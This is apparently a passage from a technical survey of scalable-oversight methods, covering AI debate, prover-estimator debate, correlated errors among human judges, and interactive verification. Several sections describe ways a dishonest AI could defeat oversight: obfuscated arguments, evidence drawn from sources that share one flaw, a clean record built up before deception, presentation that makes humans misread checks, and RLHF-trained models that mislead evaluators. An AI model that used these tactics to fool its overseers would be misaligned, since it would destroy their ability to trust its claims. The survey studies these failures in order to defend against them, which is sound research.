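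The proof uses two oracles that differ in one answer, chosen so that the claim is true with one oracle and false with the other. When the claim is false, a dishonest prover can follow the honest prover's steps but use the answer from the oracle that makes the claim true. The verifier then receives exactly the messages that an honest prover would send about a true claim. It can detect the deception only by asking the oracle the one question whose answer was changed, which is unlikely if it asks only a small share of the relevant questions.

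Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as rephrasing each question. This protects against human mistakes that affect only a few wordings of a question, but it makes the claim about every clause more work to check. Suppose M uses 11 wordings of the question about each clause and takes the majority answer. Reversing the judgement on a clause then takes six changed answers, but there are now 11,000 questions, and M tolerates changes to only five of them. The spot-check protocol therefore needs 4,400 human answers, more than four times as many as reading each clause once. More wordings would not bring the number below 4,000.

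No other way of asking about single clauses can be very robust here. The clause that M queries least often accounts for at most one in 1,000 questions, and changing the answers to those questions is enough to hide that the clause is bad.

A claim with a wide margin can also be fragile if the result depends on an early answer. For example, M might first query which country's law governs the contract and then make 1,000 queries about the clauses under that law. An error in the first answer alone could then change the result completely. UK AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one such point. It asks whether the theorems showing that error correction can make unreliable computations reliable have a counterpart for arguments in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. UK AISI calls for experiments with people on how much small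 changes affect the outcome of oversight protocols.

The last result from Chen and colleagues avoids the impossibility proof without any robustness by using a low-degree oracle, whose answers come from a polynomial of limited degree over a large finite set of numbers. Two different such polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so nobody can change one answer without changing nearly all the others, and one question at a random point exposes a lie. This could work for a database, since a standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, but it does not suit a human judge, who cannot answer questions at random points.

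### The noisy oracle problem

Researchers studied wrong answers from an oracle long before the first theorems about AI debate. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), a paper from a 1988 conference, considers a verifier with limited time who consults a truthful oracle with unlimited computing power. An adversary can block or alter most of the messages between them, but some share gets through intact. If one answer in ten is correct, a verifier who asks the same question 44 times has a 99% chance of receiving at least one correct answer, but still has to work out which one it is.

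In another version of the model, the verifier consults several oracles, at least one truthful and at least one a cheater. Feige and colleagues compare this to a court in which two lawyers know every detail of a case and a busy judge has to find out which is telling the truth. Their method turns the question into a game that the first player can win only if the answer is yes. Two oracles that disagree play against each other, and the verifier checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins. This is harder if the verifier cannot tell which oracle sent which answer, because a cheater can support the right answer and then discredit it with bad moves. Feige and colleagues solve this by having the verifier track a whole table of game positions at once.

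They prove that a polynomial-time verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE this way, even if most of the answers are wrong. In the version where the verifier cannot tell the oracles apart and the adversary sees the truthful messages first, it can settle only those problems. Irving and colleagues found the same class for debate in 2018.

The verifier can tolerate so many wrong answers partly because the errors are tied to individual messages rather than particular questions, so repeating a question eventually gets a correct answer. Repetition doesn't help with a human who misjudges clause 412, because they give the same wrong answer all 44 times. The verifier in this model also makes no mistakes of its own and can always check the end of the game. In debate, the unreliable oracles correspond to the debaters, and the verifier corresponds to the human.

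The method therefore does not carry over to unreliable human judges. Suppose ten lawyers read clause 412 and at least one of them judges it correctly. The clause is already a leaf question, so if the lawyers disagree, the verifier has no simpler question to test them with. It can count their answers, but the majority may be wrong.

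## Majority votes over judgements, and errors that are shared

A majority vote among the lawyers works well when their mistakes are independent. If each of 11 lawyers independently misjudges clause 412 with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. But if all 11 rely on the same textbook, and the textbook is wrong about such clauses with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong one time in ten, as often as a single lawyer.

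Independence of this kind became important in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which introduced the prover-estimator debate protocol. The first version, from June 2025, included a model of fallible human judges and a majority-vote method for correcting their mistakes. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem and no longer contains that model.

### Obfuscated arguments

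The protocol addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 and had encountered in debates between people. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so that one is false but neither debater can find out which. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime. But A divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B has to name the range where this is false, and nobody knows a fast way to find it. If B guesses, A splits the chosen range into ten again, and after 12 rounds the chance that B has guessed right every time is one in a trillion. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, while the 2023 protocol makes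 A write out the whole argument.

### The prover and the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, B does not have to find the flaw. A is the prover, who splits claims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. B is the estimator, who only states probabilities. In the revised version, a debate goes like this:

1. A answers the main question, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. A earns a small reward if a random draw with B's probability matches A's answer.
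2. A says whether B's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. B states a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using B's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the claim. A's reward is the difference between this result and B's earlier probability. It counts in A's favour if A named the right direction and against A otherwise.
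5. A picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and A's reward depends on how far B's probability is from the judge's answer.

B loses whatever A gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round. The judge answers a question only in the last round. A less formal account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), also has the judge check whether B's estimates are consistent from one round to the next, whereas the formal protocol checks this by calculation.

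In the example of the large number, B can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This agrees with B's opening statement that the number is not prime, and it gives each range a probability of 0.9 of containing no factor. A must then pick a range and say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If A always says it is too low, A gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages out to zero. Always saying it is too high also averages zero, so A gains nothing on average if A cannot find the flaw.

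Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any A there is a suitable B that needs only moderately more computation than A. Their proof builds B by correcting its estimates wherever A could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure because it requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds such a B. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving adds that B must also have the knowledge that A has. If A is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that B cannot defend against.

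### Stability

A dishonest B can use the same estimates against a true claim. If the number really is prime, B can still say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. B is completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 off on each range, so A gains little by exposing the error. With 99 ranges, B is only about 0.01 off on each. The protocol cannot distinguish this true claim from an obfuscated false one, and it is designed to reject both. Its guarantee for true claims therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim.

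The June 2025 version called a decomposition (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim, conditional on the answers to earlier ones, by at most ε changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρε, where ρ is below 1. If ε = 0.05 and the main claim requires ten subclaims, all of them true, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.95 lowers the probability of the main claim to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This fall of 0.40 is eight times ε, so the argument is unstable. If the main claim instead requires only a majority of 11 subclaims, all of them true, the same change lowers its probability by about six in a million.

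The revised version attributes the error in the original theorem to this definition, because conditional probabilities don't cover every estimate B could make. For example, B might give a probability of 0.95 that all 11 subclaims are true and 0.05 that all are false. If they are all true, B's probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.05. But given that the first subclaim is false, the others are certain to be false, so their conditional probabilities are off by 1 and the old definition sets no limit on the damage.

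Under the corrected definition, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has an overall probability of at most ε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related, and ρ may be greater than 1. Li and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory.

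The table shows the probability that the main claim's answer is wrong when each true subclaim has a 0.05 chance of being marked false.

| Main claim requires | True subclaims | Independent errors | Most damaging pattern of errors | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 |
| A majority of 11 | 11 | 0.000006 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | 0.00000002 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
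| A majority of 99 | 50 | 0.92 | 1 | 50 |

When all ten subclaims must hold, errors do the most damage if no two ever coincide. If all ten always failed together, the main claim would fail only 5% of the time. By contrast, a majority vote over 11 is most vulnerable when six fail together, which makes its error rate about 16,000 times what it would be with independent errors.

### What the theorem guarantees

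The revised Theorem 6.1 concerns a debate with d levels of splitting and q subclaims in each split. Its two parts are:

- **Completeness.** Suppose A can answer every question in the decomposition, and the decomposition is ρ-stable, each on at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions. Then A has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any B, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.
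- **Soundness.** For every A, there is a B that limits A's average payoff over all questions to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the probability that A's answer is right, and a larger B can make η smaller.

Only completeness requires stability. If a dishonest A makes an unstable argument that nobody can untangle, a suitable B still keeps A's payoff low on average. An honest A may lose if a true claim has only unstable arguments, so a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

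For example, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest A that satisfies the conditions on every question earns at least 1/256. An A that is right half the time earns at most 1/512 + η, so η must be below 1/512 to separate the two. The bound on the size of B grows as 2^(3q)/η². With q = 10 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, but with q = 99 it has 90 digits. Stable arguments tend to rest on many pieces of evidence, so this growth is a serious limitation.

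Li and colleagues avoid it with a protocol in which B does not estimate anything. A states an answer to every subclaim. If B shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, A loses. Otherwise B draws a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters to the result. If A's main claim is false, each draw leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so the judge catches A with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is one in 64. About 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

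In this protocol, the human is again an oracle whose answers define the truth. Suppose instead that the human misjudges 1% of the leaf questions that come up when A is honest. A truthful A then gets through 190 debates without a loss only 15% of the time. The verifier could allow a few losses, but a dishonest A may lose as few as one debate in 64, or 1.6%, even with a faultless judge. The human's error rate therefore has to be clearly below 1.6%, and each further level of splitting divides that figure by four.

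Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They trained models with one to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The estimator did not become reliably better at judging subclaims, and in the smallest model its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed, and in a sample debate one of its subclaims had no direct connection to the claim it was meant to support. Stronger language models acted as the judge, with a majority vote over several checks of each leaf question, but the rewards remained noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

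Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, rather than from the scale of the experiment. Their evidence for this claim is weak because the models were small and the debates were shallow. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels instead of on the protocol's rewards.

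### A population of fallible judges

The June 2025 version also proposed a way to obtain stable arguments, using a model that separates the human's answers from the truth. The model has one ground-truth oracle O* and a probability distribution over human oracles, so each debate in effect draws a person at random. That person's answers may differ from O* because of mistakes or because the right answer is open to reasonable doubt.

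A task is s-supported if, for every question in the instructions, there are s other questions that each provide evidence about the answer. For clause 412, these might include whether a court has ever enforced such a clause against a client, or whether a standard commentary lists it as safe. A random person's answer to each of these questions must match the true answer to the original question with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the length of the input. This must hold regardless of the answers to the other evidence questions. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each piece of evidence can be wrong at most one time in 40,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an accuracy of 2/3 would also be enough with more pieces of evidence per question.

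The construction follows a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It replaces each question at the bottom of the argument with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. At every higher level, the new instructions repeat everything below several times with fresh evidence and take the majority before continuing. With 11 repetitions at each of three levels, every original question needs 1,331 (11³) independent pieces of evidence.

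Theorem 8.3 of the June 2025 version states that, if s is large enough, the new instructions have an (ε, 1/2)-stable decomposition and give the true answer with probability above 1 − ε/(4n) over the choice of person. The required s grows exponentially with the depth of the argument.

With this construction, safety depends on people's errors being independent. The debate is now about what the new instructions output, and soundness only prevents A from misreporting that output. If people misjudge many pieces of evidence for the same reason, the instructions themselves may approve a dangerous clause, and A wins by reporting their output correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that one must therefore know that the task is s-supported, which calls to the oracles cannot verify.

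For example, all 11 pieces of evidence may favour clause 412 because the clause is harmless, or because every piece rests on the same outdated court decision. To tell these cases apart, one has to know where the evidence came from.

Under the corrected definition, the construction would not produce stability anyway, because the definition allows errors to coincide. A claim that requires ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If a majority over 11 pieces of evidence replaces each subclaim, six pieces can fail together, and ρ rises to 18.3. With more votes, ρ rises further, approaching 20. For its completeness guarantee, the revised version instead assumes that A can find a stable decomposition. It also returns to a single human oracle that defines the right answers.

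### How many votes a correlated vote is worth

The effect of shared errors on a majority vote is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n votes, each wrong with probability p, and the correlation between the errors of any two votes is r. The variance of the share of wrong votes is the sum of n individual terms and n(n − 1) terms for pairs, divided by n²:

variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent votes, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated votes have the same variance as

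n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this effective number of votes approaches 1/r. A correlation of only 0.01 caps it at 100.

| Votes | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,001 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number can make a majority look safer than it is. If each vote is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority of 100 independent votes is practically never wrong. A very large number of votes with r = 0.01 has the same variance, but its majority can be wrong much more often, depending on how people share their errors:

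| How often each person errs | Chance that the majority of very many votes is wrong |
|---|---|
| 7% on half of the questions, 13% on the other half | Practically 0 |
| Always on one question in 900, otherwise 9.9% | 0.11% |
| Just over half the time on one question in 180, otherwise 9.8% | 0.56% |

In all three rows, the average error rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.01. The last two rows have a shared blind spot, and adding votes cannot reduce their error rate below the figure shown. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, applies this argument to the majority votes in Theorem 8.3. For a given correlation, a blind spot that misleads just over half of the voters is about five times as harmful as one that misleads everybody, because it can affect more questions. The post treats the one that misleads everybody as the worst case.

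If everybody errs on the same one question in 900, a developer needs to test about 2,700 questions with known answers for a 95% chance of seeing such a blind spot even once. The forum post suggests using past debates to estimate the correlation, and rejecting majority votes whose worst possible error rate is too high. It acknowledges that a patient debater could first build up a clean record. A dishonest A can also choose evidence from sources that share a flaw, even if most sources do not.

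A bias can also affect a whole type of question. Commenting on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Suppose A can word the same question to get either a yes or a no from the human, and B must state a probability before A chooses the wording. If B says 0.5, A gains 0.5 with either wording, and if B says anything else, A can gain more, so Steiner concluded that B has no defence.

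Irving replied that a systematic bias can make the instructions unsafe no matter how well training works. His example was automated safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### Barnes's assessment

Barnes praised the technical work in the June 2025 paper but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always regarded them as a problem for completeness. The difficulty is telling dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile, and a protocol that rejects both does not do this. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested the result should still matter to people who had thought obfuscation also threatened soundness.

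She noted that the original definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition admits these arguments, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. If ten subclaims must all hold at each of three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest A a payoff of only 1/10,000. The protocol by Li and colleagues then needs on the order of 1,000 debates to expose a false claim, which is also the number of leaves in the tree.

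Barnes sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The second is that a better protocol might detect when the debaters would be able to tell which branch contained a flaw, if there were one. In mathematics, for example, an expert can sometimes see quickly that a proposed lemma is wrong. Such a protocol could accept some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject. Even so, an AI might know some things for which there is no argument that people can understand.

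### Correlated evidence in automated alignment research

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* discusses shared errors as a central problem. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do safety research on their own successor, and the developer combines the results into one estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). In the paper's example, ten research papers each provide evidence against scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

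Suppose scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and each study gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the successor is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each study would be reassuring with probability 0.9 even if the successor were scheming. After the same ten results, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and further studies based on the same theory cannot reduce it.

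*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies three sources of shared error. The AI agents have the same weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and the research relies on common methods and assumptions. Because the agents are similar, their research may be more correlated than work by different people. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new AI system learned to manipulate its own training, all the studies that had assumed it could not would fail together.

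A group of studies can share errors even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs is not enough. Suppose three studies are each wrong with probability 0.1, and any two are both wrong with probability 0.01, as if they were independent. The third could still be wrong whenever the other two are. All three would then fail together 1% of the time, ten times as often as independent studies would. If the safety assessment depends on at least one of them being right, it would also fail ten times as often.

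The paper argues that existing oversight protocols do not handle this well because they assume that the answers to subquestions are easy to combine. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can express some dependence, since it states a probability for every combination of answers. But the rule that turns those answers into a verdict must also be right, and Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify it. If the rule accepts a conclusion because most of ten studies support it, and the studies share a false assumption, the conclusion can be wrong even when every leaf question about the individual studies is answered correctly.

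The developer could reduce the problem by basing the assessment on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever selects them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would measure how much information they preserve. People would have fewer results to check and fewer correlations to model. A good score would not show that the original conclusions were true, because the agent could predict them well from new studies that rely on the same false theory.

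## The judge who carries out a check incorrectly

A person can know exactly how to check a claim and still make a mistake in carrying out the check. Zhang and colleagues calculate how such mistakes affect soundness and completeness in their model, where a human verifier questions a single AI system.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) set out an earlier version of the theory, which relied on an idealized "Effective Verifier". According to *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), more rounds made both kinds of error rarer in that version. If the human can make mistakes, more rounds still protect against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

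### One round of checking

Suppose an AI supports a claim with a list of 1,000 facts, and the claim can be false only if at least 100 of them are. In each round, the human draws a fact at random, the AI points to the record that supports it, and the human compares the two. Three numbers describe the round:

- **q** is an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. Here it is 0.9, because at least one draw in ten hits a false fact.
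- **c** is a lower limit on the chance that the human executes the check correctly.
- **a** is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI defending a true claim answers adequately, which means truthfully and with everything the human needs for the check.

A false claim fails the check if the draw hits a false fact and the human compares it correctly. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the probability that a false claim passes is at most

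1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the bound is 0.905. This covers the worst case, in which the human records a pass after every mistake.

### How passed checks add up

The verifier keeps an evidence value that starts at 1 and is divided by 1 − c(1 − q) after each passed check. The verifier accepts the claim when this value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on false acceptance, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 20. It rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before the value reaches the threshold. In the example, each pass multiplies the value by about 1.105, so the verifier accepts after 31 passes, when the value rises from 19.98 to 22.1.

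*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works by treating the evidence value as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets all of it on each check passing. If the claim is false, a pass has probability at most 0.905 and multiplies the wealth by 1/0.905, so no bet makes money on average. The probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1/20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 dollars would end with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible when no bet makes money on average.

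This result is Ville's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can greatly exceed its average at one fixed time. Ville's inequality covers all times at once.

If every check is equally strong, a shorter proof works, because the probability of 31 passes in a row is at most 0.905³¹, or 4.5%. Ville's inequality is useful when the checks differ in strength and the human chooses them during the dialogue. The 5% limit then holds however the AI adapts its answers, as long as q and c are valid in every round.

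### True claims that fail

A true claim always passes a round if the AI answers adequately and the human carries out the check correctly. Its chance of acceptance is therefore at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed to reach the threshold. The table shows this minimum for a 5% limit on false acceptance and an AI that always answers adequately (a = 1).

| q | c | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim is accepted |
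|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 31 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 95% |

Slips hardly change the number of passes needed, but they greatly weaken the guarantee for true claims. With q = 0.9, lowering c from 1 to 0.95 adds only two passes, yet the guarantee for a true claim falls from 100% to 20%. This guarantee depends on how the human's slip rate compares with the chance that a check exposes a false claim. For the guarantee to be 90%, slips must be about 28 times rarer than exposures, or about one slip in 280 checks when q = 0.9.

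Inadequate answers from the AI have the same effect as slips. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.99, lowering a from 1 to 0.99 reduces the guarantee from 75% to 56%.

The product is a lower bound because it is based on the assumption that every slip by the human causes a true claim to be rejected. If only half of the slips produced a failed check, the 20% in the third row would become 46%.

Rejecting true claims also makes acceptance weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the acceptance rates equal the bounds for q = 0.9 and c = 0.95. The verifier then accepts 20% of true claims and 4.5% of false ones, so about 18% of the claims it accepts are false. With q = 0.5, that share falls to about 5%.

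If slips are random, it would help to have the human repeat a failed check and reject the claim only if it fails again. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.95, a false claim then fails a round with probability at least 0.1 × 0.95², or about 0.09, and reaching the threshold takes 32 passes. A true claim fails a round only if the human slips twice, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance rises from 20% to 92%.

Random checks work much less well for a claim that a single bad fact can make false. For the claim that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable, q is 0.999. With c = 0.95, the verifier needs about 3,150 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is close to zero. If an honest opponent in a debate names the bad clause, q is 0, as in the last row of the table, and a single check is enough. But c must then hold for whichever clause a dishonest opponent picks.

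### Effort, load and fatigue

Zhang and colleagues represent fatigue partly by a limit on the number of rounds. Their conference schedule has 100 requirements, which the human checks at random with c = 0.9. To limit false acceptance to 5%, the verifier needs 332 passes before accepting. The human may want to follow up on suspicious entries, but only the random draws have a known chance of exposing a conflict. If each question has only a one-in-five chance of being a random draw, the verifier needs 1,663 passes. A human who can manage only 20 rounds would therefore reject every schedule, even a valid one.

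The value of c also depends on the person and the task. Zhang and colleagues propose the formula

c = f(e, s) × exp(−ℓ / r(s)).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, s is the person's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much the person must read and keep in mind. The function f is at most 1 and never falls as effort or expertise increases, and r never falls as expertise increases. Splitting a fixed amount of effort over more checks can therefore lower c for each check.

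Soundness sets a minimum number of checks and completeness sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the range that meets both requirements the "effective region". In one example with strong checks (q = 0.2), they allow 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection. If c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round, a review can have from 2 to 11 checks. In a version where the checks share a fixed amount of effort, the maximum rises from 4 checks to 10 as the total effort grows from 20 units to 180, while the minimum stays at 2. The parameters are illustrative and do not come from measurements of people.

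*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models people reviewing the actions of AI agents, finds that sending tired reviewers more actions to check can make oversight less safe.

### When small checks beat one large check

Splitting a large check into small ones has a cost, since the human must execute all of them correctly and has less effort to spend on each. Under the formula, n small checks are more likely to all go right than one large check only if their total load is lower by more than

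r(s) × ln[ f(E, s) / f(E/n, s)ⁿ ],

where E is the total effort and each small check gets an equal share.

The paper's main example is matrix multiplication. An AI claims that the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, is C. The human can multiply A and B in full or use a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The test draws a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. With the other entries of t fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes A(Bt) − Ct, so this difference is zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

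| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If false acceptance is limited to 5% and false rejection to 10%, only the set of five tests meets both limits. Four tests would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. The full multiplication has q = 0, so its 6.2% error rate comes entirely from human slips. The five tests do slightly worse on true claims only because Zhang and colleagues assume that the AI's answers to them are inadequate 1% of the time.

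The result depends heavily on the assumed load of the full multiplication. If that load were half as large, the full multiplication would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones. It would then meet both limits and do better than the five tests on true claims.

In an early test of whether small checks work, the research organization Ought (2020) asked people to evaluate one step of an argument each. Their combined answers distinguished some valid arguments from invalid ones better than chance. But Zhang and colleagues note that judgements of single steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

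### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defends an answer and another verifies it. The first model gives its answer with a few subclaims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest subclaim, and the first model may then change its answer. The simulations measure how often the verifier accepts the first answer without change. They use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic fields.

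| Questions | Defender and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
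| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini pair gave too few wrong answers to tell. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude verifier accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair did much better, but 41% of the answers it accepted unchanged were wrong.

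Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. This may be because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the verifier is also likely to struggle, but seven accepted mistakes are too few to be sure.

These results do not test the theorems, because the verifier in the simulations follows no prescribed checks or evidence threshold and can accept an answer without asking anything. Sedoc and colleagues interpreted the failure on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that the effective region was empty. In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues more cautiously suggested that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, but said that the results do not identify q or c.

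### An AI that adapts to the human

The soundness proof requires c to hold at every point the dialogue can reach, after the human has seen the AI's latest answer, so a good average is not enough. A human who always misreads clause 412, and no other, is right about 99.9% of randomly drawn clauses. But c is zero for clause 412, so if that is the only bad clause, passed checks provide no evidence that the contract is good.

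A dishonest AI can also lower c without lying, by giving an accurate answer in a form that makes the human more likely to misread the check. The table shows what happens if the verifier assumes c = 0.95 and aims for a 5% false acceptance rate, but the AI's presentation lowers the true value of c.

| True c when the claim is false | False acceptance with q = 0.9, 31 passes | False acceptance with q = 0.5, 5 passes |
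|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 44% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Experiments suggest that the way a solution is presented affects how accurately people check it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check AI solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive layouts of the same content. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Each solution had four to seven steps, so people might be more accurate when checking a single step.

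The AI's tone also affects whether people report errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. With hedged wording, 50.4% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. People noticed only 39% of omissions, the most common error in reasoning that AI models produced on their own. Each participant made one quick judgment about a scenario with no clear right answer, so tone may have less effect on a judge making a prescribed comparison with fixed records.

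Training can push an AI towards answers that people misjudge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on human approval. Afterwards, people's error rate in evaluating the models' work rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

Zhang and colleagues use the same c for soundness and completeness, but their proofs do not require this. Soundness depends on how well the human checks a false claim when the AI is trying to mislead, and completeness on how well the human checks a true claim when the AI is honest. Suppose q = 0.5 and c is at least 0.3 with a misleading AI but 0.99 with an honest one that presents its evidence clearly. The verifier then needs 19 passes to keep false acceptance below 5%, and a true claim still has an 83% chance of being accepted. The developer would still have to show that no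 presentation can push c below 0.3, and Zhang and colleagues give no method for doing so.

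## Errors of the human in amplification

Amplification reaches the questions that the human gets wrong even though no opponent looks for them, because it in effect works through the whole tree of questions, while a debate follows only one branch. For the contract of 1,000 clauses, some copy of the AI always gets the question about clause 412. The human can also make mistakes higher in the tree, because at every node (one question and the work of answering it) somebody has to choose the subquestions and combine the answers.

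### A human who consults copies of the same process

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes an idealized form of amplification in which a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH".

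A real system can only approximate this. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a model X takes the role of the human's copies and learns to imitate the combined answers. A second model, H′, learns to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers, and it replaces the human when the system generates training examples. If training goes well, X behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

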